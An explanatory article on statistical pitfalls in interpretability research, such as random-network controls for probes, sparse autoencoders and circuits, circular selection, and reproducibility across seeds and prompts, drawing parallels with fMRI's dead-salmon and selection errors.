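fMRI measures brain activity indirectly, through blood flow, whereas a computer can record every number an artificial neural network calculates. Yet several tools that researchers use to explain those numbers also give plausible results for untrained networks. Some of these results repeat the error that the dead salmon study demonstrated, by searching many measurements without correcting for the number of comparisons. Others are harder to dismiss, because an untrained network still passes on information from its input, and the tool correctly detects it.

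### Weights, activations and four tools

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, the weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them little by little until the network does its task well, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The network activations are the numbers that come out of the layers, and they differ from one input to the next. (Despite the name, they have no connection with activation in a brain scan.)

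Much interpretability research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Every layer then updates each token's list using information from other tokens. The standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers and uses lists of 768 numbers.

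Researchers use several tools to make sense of a network:

- An attribution map scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. For a program that classifies images, this is usually a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map.
- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is above a cut-off.
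- A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. They often check the claim by switching off everything else and seeing whether the behaviour remains.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

The idea behind the sparse autoencoder is that a network may represent each concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and may represent many more concepts than it has activations. For one token's list of activations, x, the autoencoder looks for

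x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a feature, a fixed list of numbers as long as x, and each z is the strength of that feature for this token. In the standard version, training minimises

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The second term penalizes using many features at once, so most feature strengths end up at zero. A person can then read the texts in which one feature is strong and try to name what they have in common. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

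### Checks from 2018 and 2019

A random-network control repeats an analysis on a network with the same design but partly or wholly random weights. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this for saliency maps and found that a map could still look plausible after they had randomised the weights. If a map looks convincing whether or not the network has learned anything, its appearance is not evidence of what the network learned. This account comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique by Méloux and colleagues that they later revised. It also cites studies from 2018 and 2019 in which probes recovered linguistic information surprisingly well from randomised embeddings.

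A probe may also learn a property by itself instead of detecting it in the activations, which *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes as a common criticism. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. In a control task, researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same probe to predict it. If the probe does nearly as well on arbitrary labels as on real ones, its accuracy mostly shows how much it can memorise. Researchers can also compress the activations before training, so that the probe has fewer weights to memorise with.

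The control task tests the probe, but a probe can pass it and still do just as well on an untrained network. Testing the network requires a separate random-network control.

### An uncorrected search in a random BERT

Méloux and colleagues set out to produce a dead-salmon result. They gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. For each layer they calculated the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They tested whether each component correlated with the sentiment of the sentence, favourable or unfavourable, and coloured every result that had p < 0.05.

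Several cells of the chart showed correlations. With 12 layers and, say, 50 components in each, 600 tests would produce about 30 false positives. The correlations were individually weak, and the team did not expect them to survive a Bonferroni correction or control of the false discovery rate. So far this is the same problem as in the salmon study, with components in place of voxels.

The team also trained a probe on the same random network, and it predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training set better than guessing would. Correcting for the number of tests is no help against this result. The probe works because the information is really there, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a random embedding gives each word two numbers:

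| Word | First number | Second number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| superb | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| moving | 0.2 | −1.1 |
| dull | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| dreadful | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Nobody chose these numbers for their meaning, but a probe can still sort the words correctly by labelling a word favourable when its second number is negative. This takes some luck with only two numbers per word, but with BERT's 768, a linear rule exists for practically any division of up to 769 words into two groups. The rule also works on new reviews, because they reuse the same words and the network gives each word the same embedding every time. The later random layers scramble the numbers, but in the same way for every sentence, so much of the information survives.

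The probe's success shows that the activations contain information about sentiment. It would be a false positive if researchers took it as evidence that the network has learned to represent sentiment, because an untrained network has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the quantity researchers measured and the claim they made about it.

### Comparing with many random networks

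Their remedy is to stop comparing a probe with guessing and compare it with probes on random networks. The researcher randomises the network B times, trains a new probe each time and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe on the trained network is 80% accurate, and B, the number of random networks, is 20. If none of the random networks reaches 80%, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. If one of them reaches 81%, p is 2/21, or 0.095, which is above the cut-off.

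The formula adds 1 because it counts the trained network as one of the group. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so it would have a 1 in 21 chance of ranking first. A permutation test works the same way, but with shuffled labels instead of random networks. The test is valid for any B, but it is less sensitive when B is small. With 100 random networks, p can be as low as 1/101, or 0.0099, and the trained network can pass at 0.05 even if four of the random ones match it.

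A control that randomises all the weights can still leave some dead-salmon results, although the paper says it can't. The formula only guarantees that a random network will pass no more than 5% of the time. Testing several layers also requires a correction for the number of layers. For BERT's 12 layers, the Bonferroni cut-off would be 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and p can't get that low with fewer than 239 random networks. It would take less computation to record the best score across all the layers of each random network, as brain researchers record the highest t value in each shuffled map.

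### What training added for three probes

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks:

| What the probe predicts | Trained network | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer far better | No layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech, such as noun or verb | BERT | Better, with a peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better |
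| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m, a small language model | Far better, even from the embeddings alone | Final layers better |

The sentiment test used 1,000 sentences. The gap between BERT and the random networks widened towards the later layers, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Counting favourable and unfavourable words already works well for judging film reviews, so this kind of probe may gain little from BERT's training.

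BERT's outer layers contain information about whether a word is a noun or a verb, but much of it is available from the word itself and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison with random layers measures only what training added. The paper suggests that a property that can't be read directly off the words would make a useful contrast.

For the places, the team kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. They measured the probe's success by R², the share of the variation in latitude and longitude that it accounted for. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. In the final layers the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the average of the random networks, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference.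 But the difference was small, and it amounted to so many standard deviations because the random networks' scores hardly varied.

Other types of network show the same pattern. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied linear probes to the activations of a network that designs drug molecules, using 32,054 molecules. The probes for how drug-like a molecule is scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained network of the same design. The untrained network did marginally better for the molecules' size and weight, and its score for every property was within 0.036 of the trained network's.

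Trained and untrained networks can also be compared without probing. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) describes simulations in which researchers tried to read two hidden numbers off a small network. Once the network was wide enough, a linear probe could read them from random activations as well as from trained ones. But in the trained network, nearly all the variation in the activations lay along two directions that matched the hidden numbers, while in the random network it was spread over hundreds. Measuring how well the hidden numbers predicted the activations, instead of the reverse, therefore distinguished the two networks at every width.

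### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many to check by hand, so researchers have automated the job. One language model reads texts in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. The feature's interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are. On a common scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

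Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score depends on the network having learned anything. They used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread;
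- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- the model exactly as it was before training began;
- the trained model with its embeddings replaced by fresh random noise at every token, so that the same word never had the same numbers twice.

They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise version were close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had also found that scores differed between trained and random networks, but their transformer had only one layer.

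The noise version is informative because it used the trained weights and still scored close to guessing. In all the other versions, a given word always entered the network as the same numbers. This fits Heap and colleagues' measurements of how many different tokens each feature responded to. Most features in the randomised models responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers, whereas features in the trained model became less tied to single tokens from layer to layer. A feature that responds to only one word is easy to describe and predict, so it can score highly without representing anything the network has learned.

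The paper first appeared under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current version makes the narrower claim that a high average score is not evidence that the autoencoders captured what a trained network has learned. It does not claim that they failed to do so.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also got high interpretability scores, but their features did not recur when the researchers trained a new autoencoder from a different random start. Testing reproducibility therefore revealed a difference that the scores did not show. Reproducibility is an imperfect test, because some features of the trained GPT-2 also failed to recur, and more training data reduced their number only up to a point.

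In some studies the control separates trained and random networks clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features directly in the activations, without an autoencoder, and ran the same search on randomised versions of three language models:

| Model | Average score, trained | Average score, random | Candidate features that passed in the random model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
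| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The random scores were above 0.5 because similar embeddings remained similar after passing through random weights. The gap is large, but the researchers used only one random version of each model, and with B = 1 the formula for p can't give a value below 0.5. A few dozen random versions would have been enough to test whether the gap was significant.

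### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They worked mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a trained language model from Google, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one baseline, the directions (the d's) were fixed at random values. In another, the part that determines when each feature is active stayed random. A milder baseline, "soft-frozen", let training adjust each direction only if it stayed close to its random starting point.

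On the usual measures, the baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing a fact in the network without disturbing related facts.

The match is less complete than these figures suggest. The soft-frozen baseline was the best of the baselines at reproducing the activations, accounting for 79% of their variation against 85% for the fully trained autoencoder, but its directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The two baselines with truly random parts accounted for only 58% and 60%. They also did worse at editing facts, with scores of about 0.6, and when the random part determined which features were active, only about 30% of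 the features were easy to interpret. The exception was reading off a concept, where autoencoders with fixed random directions did as well as trained ones. The paper's explanation is that some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance.

The same team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check which ones the autoencoders found. In the more realistic of two versions, where some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best found 43%. They found the common features and missed the rare ones. In the simpler version, where all features were equally common, one type found 99.9%, so the method can work under favourable conditions.

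This is stronger evidence against the scores than against the networks. Gemma was fully trained in every comparison, and its activations may well contain meaningful features that the scores don't distinguish from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their results a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### Circuits

Random networks can also yield circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of very small networks that found several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even when the weights were random. It also cites a 2025 proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues that methods for matching a network to a simpler algorithm can in general match a random network too. In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues published a set of statistical tests for circuits, which *The Dead Salmons* describes as the closest existing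 version of what it recommends.

### Is a high score on a random network a mistake?

The tools may still be right, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. A random network computes something, and if it preserves the structure of its input, an autoencoder that finds this structure has described the network faithfully. Language already has structure that suits autoencoders, because most concepts are rare and particular words signal them. Chess positions lack this structure, since a useful concept such as a fork need not be rare. In an earlier study that Heap and colleagues cite, autoencoders trained on chess games did considerably better on trained transformers than on random ones, as this explanation would predict.

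The reply probably doesn't cover everything. Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small random network. Before the network, data with hidden sparse structure were much easier to describe with a few features than plain noise was. Afterward the difference nearly disappeared, apparently because the network had made the noise easier to describe too. So some of the structure may come from the network's design rather than the data. The team did not determine which cause matters more in language models.

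Either way, a score on a trained network means little until a researcher specifies what it should beat. The controls answer different questions:

| Control | What a better score on the real network shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled labels | The activations are related to the property | Whether the relation comes from the input or from training |
| Random numbers in place of activations | The activations carry information about the property | The same |
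| A classifier that sees only the text | The activations carry more than this classifier can get from the text | Whether a random network would do as well |
| All weights random | Training added something to the input and the design | Whether the network uses it |
| Weights random, embeddings trained | The layers after the embeddings added something | What the embeddings had learned |
| Autoencoder with random parts | Training the autoencoder improved the score | Whether its features are the network's own |

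Replacing activations with random numbers is the weakest of these controls for showing that a network learned something. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) used this control when it probed BERT for elements of fiction such as time and character, matching the random numbers to the variance of the real activations. The random numbers contain no information about the text, so a randomly initialized BERT would probably have beaten them too.

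A control described as random can also carry information from the trained model. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compressed a trained model's activations into 64 random combinations and probed those. The paper notes that the combinations still carry some of the original information, so probing them tests how much survives compression and does not provide a baseline for chance.

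Researchers who compare language models with brain recordings now also use random networks. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) treats models with random weights as a matched reference. This shows how well a network can predict brain responses before any training, from its design, its tokenization and the fitting procedure alone.

The same control works when the tool is another AI system. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) asked the language model Claude to infer a small network's task from its weights. Some of the networks were untrained, and the prompt always offered that as a possible answer. If Claude confidently named a task for an untrained network, the answer reflected its expectations and not the weights.

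Most of these controls take little computation. According to Méloux and colleagues, several need at most one extra run of the network, and none of the post-hoc methods requires retraining it. However, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) warns that a procedure that rejects every random case tested may still accept others. The paper also found that its tests were not very sensitive on positive controls for sparse autoencoders, which are cases meant to pass. A strict control can therefore discard real features, much as a Bonferroni correction discards real responses in the brain.

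## Which interpretability habits repeat fMRI's selection errors?

Comparing a trained network with random ones can show that a result depends on training, but not that the effect is as large as reported or would appear again with other prompts, settings or models. Some fMRI studies overstated effects or reported findings that didn't generalize, even when the brain responses were real, and four common interpretability habits can cause the same problems.

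### Choosing and measuring on the same prompts

A researcher looking for where a language model represents sentiment has many candidates. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, the parts of its layers that copy information from one token to another, and a sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features. If the researcher tries them all on one set of prompts, picks the best and reports its score on those same prompts, the analysis is circular. Brain researchers made the same error when they chose voxels by their correlation with a questionnaire and then reported that correlation from the same data.

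Noise alone can give impressive figures this way. Suppose a researcher has 50 prompts, half favourable and half unfavourable, and 10,000 features that are pure noise. The correlation between a noise feature and the label is zero on average, but in a sample of 50 it varies with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The largest of the 10,000 correlations is typically about 0.51. That feature would look like a sentiment detector, because on average it is more than one standard deviation stronger on the favourable prompts than on the unfavourable ones.

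| Noise features searched | Best correlation with 50 prompts | Best correlation with 500 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

On 50 new prompts, the selected feature's correlation would again average zero, and 95% of the time it would lie between −0.28 and 0.28. Researchers can therefore expose the mistake by testing the feature on held-out prompts, which they didn't use to select it, or by correcting for the number of features searched. A correlation of 0.5 in 50 prompts has an uncorrected p value of about 0.0002, but it would have to reach about 0.60 to be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 features.

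The clearest measurement of this selection error comes from networks that analyse EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) probes the layers of six such networks on three benchmarks, with trained and with random weights, for a total of 36 combinations. Choosing the best layer on separate validation data instead of the test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine combinations, a middle layer had seemed to beat the network's final output, but choosing the layer on validation data reversed the result. A middle layer kept its advantage in 11 combinations. The largest of these advantages, 0.202, also appeared in the network with random weights, so it came from the network's design, not its training.

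In language models, selection sometimes inflates scores only slightly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) discloses that the researchers chose the best direction for each layer on the same held-out data they reported, and argues that this favours every layer alike. This is a fair defence of the comparison between layers, though each score is still slightly too high. The scores are AUROCs, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Many were around 0.96 to 0.98, and the layer the researchers used scored within 0.006 of the best layer. Selection does the most harm when there are many candidates, few prompts and a weak true effect, and here the effect was strong.

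Layers often differ by much more than that, which gives researchers a reason to search. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses several interpretability tools to look for quirks that researchers trained into models. In steering, one of these tools, researchers add a direction to the activations and observe how the output changes. Steering worked considerably better at a middle layer for a model with a quirk about Italian food, and better at later layers for a model with a quirk about military submarines. Someone who tested only one layer could easily have missed one of the quirks.

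Nobody seems to have counted circular analyses in interpretability papers, as Kriegeskorte's group did in fMRI papers. *Position* (2026) audits well-known interpretability papers, including the one by Bricken and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, but it checks whether they disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, not how they chose their layers or heads.

Several recent papers guard against circular selection. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared all 32 layers of a model by cross-validation within the training data, so the choice of layer could not bias the test results. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) goes further by using three sets of prompts. The researchers chose candidate attention heads on one set, ranked them on the second, and froze the list before measuring any effect on the third.

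*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports a case in which splitting the data confirmed a finding rather than overturning it. Researchers divided their prompts into two halves, switched off each of the 144 attention heads in turn, and ranked the heads in each half by how much performance suffered. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.974. The top five heads from the first half also had a larger effect in the second half than any of 1,000 matched control draws.

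Splitting the data doesn't help with choices that researchers make after looking at all of it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inject a direction into a model's activations and ask the model to locate it. The model answered correctly 37.7% of the time at one common setting and 89.6% at a better-chosen one. In these sweeps over layers and strengths, the researchers chose the setting using two random seeds (starting numbers that each produce a different random draw) and scored it on a third. But they acknowledge that they picked the fixed setting for their main analysis after examining the sweep, which only a plan written beforehand would have prevented.

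Correcting for the number of features is less common, but *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) shows one way to do it. The paper tests which of 512 very active features from a small Pythia model carry information about sentiment. Its method, called knockoffs, builds a fake partner for each feature. The partner has the same relationships with the other features but no link of its own to the sentiment label. A useless feature is as likely to score below its partner as above it, so the number of partners that score higher by a given margin estimates how many useless features score higher by the same margin.

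With a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the method selected 129 features. Under the rule Enkhbayar used, at most 11 fakes can have won by the required margin, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and one more would exceed 0.1. The guarantee depends on describing the features with bell curves, which roughly fit sparse features because those are zero most of the time, though Enkhbayar chose unusually active ones. The selected features would still need a random-network control to show what training added.

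### Naming a feature from its strongest examples

Researchers often try to find out what a neuron or feature represents by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed how this can go wrong in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at individual neurons in the final layer.

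Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear name, but a different one for each collection.

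The team then checked how often this happens. Two people looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the strongest examples for a neuron, the strongest examples for a random direction in the activations, or a random sample.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets examined | Both people saw a pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
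| Random sample | 29 | 14% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern for a neuron was not evidence that the neuron was special. The average neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction resemble one another. Each collection also fills its own region of the space, so the sentences at the far end differ between collections. Some directions did follow a concept more steadily. For some neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27% of pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4% showed a consistent trend in both. About 6% would do so if trends in the two collections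 were unrelated, so most of the trends seem to have been specific to one collection.

Naming a feature this way also resembles reverse inference, the step from an active brain region to a mental process. Suppose 100 sentences in a collection of 10,000 are about songs. A feature is active in 40 of those and in 360 of the others, but its ten strongest examples are all about songs, so a researcher names it "songs". Only 10% of the 400 sentences that activate it are about songs, so anyone using it to detect songs would get nine false positives for every correct detection.

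The feature does carry information, since it is 11 times as likely to be active for a sentence about songs as for any other. That is strong evidence by the convention for Bayes factors, but songs are rare in this collection. Poldrack could calculate such a factor for Broca's area because he also counted the comparisons that did not fit the link with language. The feature's strongest examples leave out the equivalent cases, so a researcher also has to sample sentences where the feature is weak and sentences about songs where it is inactive.

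Automatic interpretability scores partly address this problem by testing a feature's description on other texts, though features of random networks can also score highly. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that most of the variation in these scores comes from how researchers set up the scoring pipeline. A difference in score between two sets of features may therefore reflect differences between two laboratories' pipelines more than differences between the features.

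As in fMRI, the remedy is to locate an effect in one dataset and measure it in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, because held-out sentences from the same collection would have confirmed each wrong name for neuron 221. Naming a feature from its strongest examples is still a reasonable way to get a first idea. Poldrack made a similar point about reverse inference, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands for that reason.

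### Reporting one circuit from one set of choices

Researchers usually look for circuits by activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. In the first, the model completes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researchers save its activations. In the second, they run a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". In the third, they run the corrupted prompt again but restore one component's activations from the first run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component matters for the answer.

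Each step involves a choice, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the choices matter. To corrupt the prompt, some researchers replace the key words with similar ones, as in the example, while others add random noise to the words' embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, importance for recalling facts peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable with word replacement. Across the settings they tested, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

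They also examined a circuit in GPT-2 small that Kevin Wang and colleagues had mapped in detail. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. When they measured the change in the answer's probability, replacement and noise each detected six of the 13 heads in the circuit's main groups, but not the same six. Noise seemed to disrupt the model itself. Some heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, but with noise they split it almost evenly between the two names.

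The choice of measure can determine whether a head is detected. In the corrupted runs with replaced names, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for a harmful head meant a drop of about 0.027. One head that Wang's group had shown to work against the right answer lowered the probability by 0.022, so it went undetected. They did detect it using the logit difference, which can fall without limit. Logits are the raw scores a model gives each possible next word before converting them to probabilities.

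Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement and the logit difference for most purposes. A shared default makes studies easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether researchers would find the same circuit with another reasonable choice.

Patching every connection in a large model one at a time takes too long, so researchers now often estimate the effects. A popular method called EAP-IG scores each connection by multiplying the change in its activation between the two prompts by the average change in output per unit of activation. The connections with the largest scores form the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran EAP-IG many times on three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's language model Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of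 connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or 0.56.

| What changed between runs | Average overlap | Average share of inputs where circuit and model disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random resample of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| A new dataset of the same general kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

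The resampling drew prompts at random from the original set, so some appeared twice and others not at all. This resampling alone replaced more than a quarter of the circuit on average. The rows cover slightly different tasks because the team did not paraphrase the prompts for one task.

Changing the settings could replace almost every connection in a circuit. In one task, Llama has to name a later year than the one in the prompt. The overlap with the most typical circuit fell to 0.086 when two settings were changed: how to combine the scores from different prompts, and what to substitute for connections the circuit leaves out. The two circuits had 28 and 10 connections, which implies that they shared only three. Yet both gave the full model's answer about 80% of the time. A researcher who ran only one version would have had no sign that a very different circuit worked equally well.

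The team's lowest overlap score, 0.071 for the task with two names, is less informative. The two circuits had six and nine connections and shared only one, but each circuit's output differed from the model's on at least 69% of inputs, so neither explained the behaviour well enough for the low overlap to matter much.

Some of the instability comes from the estimates of each connection's effect. Even with exact patching, the standard deviation of an effect across inputs was about half its average, and with the fast approximation it often exceeded the average. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a flaw in EAP-IG that explains part of this. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 9 in the first half of the change from one prompt to the other, and from 9 to 10 in the second half. The output rises by 2 per unit of activation in the first half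 and not at all in the second, so the connection contributes 18. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, 10, by the average slope, 1, and gets 10. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each step's change by that step's slope and gets 18. When the team resampled the prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

Different scores can still give different circuits for good reasons. In the circuit that Wang's group mapped, some heads are backups that take over only when the main ones fail. Wang's group found these backups by switching off several heads at once. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), the standard score ranks the backups too low, while an alternative score leaves out several other groups of heads that the circuit needs.

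Other discrepancies are plain mistakes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compares two ways of switching off a head. The one that is easier to program sets part of a layer's output to zero, but by then the layer has already mixed all its heads together. Its effects had almost no correlation (0.057) with those from the correct method, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Reporting both results would not be the right response here, because one of them is wrong.

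Readers often can't check which choices researchers made. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) rebuilt evaluations of sparse autoencoders from published descriptions and found that these left room for different pipelines. The two groups whose results it re-examined had released their materials, but according to the paper, most groups doing this kind of work do not. Vul's group also had trouble telling from the methods sections of fMRI papers what researchers had done.

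The fMRI remedy that fits this habit is to report results across settings, as in a multiverse analysis. Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the prompts at least 100 times and reporting the average overlap and how the circuit changes under other settings. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which none of the averages in the table reaches. Méloux and colleagues also write that circuit studies seldom report uncertainty.

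A circuit that is stable across resamples may still not be the only explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation errors, which standard statistics can reduce, from cases where several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well. If a network has two pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, no number of extra prompts will single one out. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, or designing interventions that can tell them apart.

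### Generalising from one model, seed or template

Interpretability researchers have studied few models closely. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on what language models know about syntax, found that 30% of the results came from BERT alone and 58% from BERT and its variants. Only 13% of the studies compared models like BERT, which read a whole sentence at once, with models like GPT-2, which read from left to right. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025) reported that the vast majority of research in its area covered three families: image networks, BERT-like models and GPT-like models. It described how far the findings generalise as a somewhat open question.

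A single network is a little like a single person in a scanner. Testing it on more prompts makes the measurement more precise but doesn't show whether the result holds for other networks. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) built maps for carrying interpretability tools from one language model to another and tested them on many pairs of models. Treating every pair as independent gave narrow confidence intervals. But the same model appears in many pairs, and resampling the models instead made the intervals two to three times as wide. Brain researchers take the same step when they base a group result on the differences between people.

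Random draws within a study can mislead too. In the same paper, a map built from only ten questions recovered between 14% and 65% of a tool's performance, depending on the seed. Another curve dipped for one of five seeds because that seed's small samples happened to contain only positive reviews. A researcher who had run only that seed might have tried to explain the dip as a real effect.

Training a tool twice can also give different answers. Delisle and Tan (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained autoencoders more than once on the same activations and compared the features. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The features a researcher would be most likely to write about were therefore less reproducible than features picked at random.

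Delisle and Tan also found the cause. In some models a few activations are enormous, and up to 99.9% of the variation lies along a single direction. Each training run builds that direction from a different mixture of features, and those features then rank as the most important. Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. So a failure to replicate across seeds doesn't always mean that a network has no stable features.

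The language model can also differ between training runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares Pythia models that started from different random weights. Heads that attend to the previous word developed similarly in each model, but their positions in the network were less consistent. A claim that models of this kind learn such heads is therefore safer than a claim about a particular head in a particular layer.

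The circuit that researchers find can also depend on how the prompts are worded. Wu and colleagues wrote 1,000 sentences from several templates to test whether GPT-2 small matches a verb to its subject, and found a circuit for each sentence. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but had almost nothing in common between groups. In one test, they tried to push the model towards plural verbs in one sentence using a circuit from another, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

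This result and the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts can both hold, because the two studies measured different things. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and they did not paraphrase the verb task. An average over many templates can stay stable even if no single sentence uses the average circuit, much as a group brain map can show a pattern that few individuals have.

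Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since nobody can test every wording. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three simple tasks in small, old models, and training might produce more unified circuits in other models. They tested models that OpenAI researchers had trained to use few connections. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the overlap didn't show that the models had merged their methods. They recommend testing any claim about a task's circuit on new templates, which they say is not yet standard practice.

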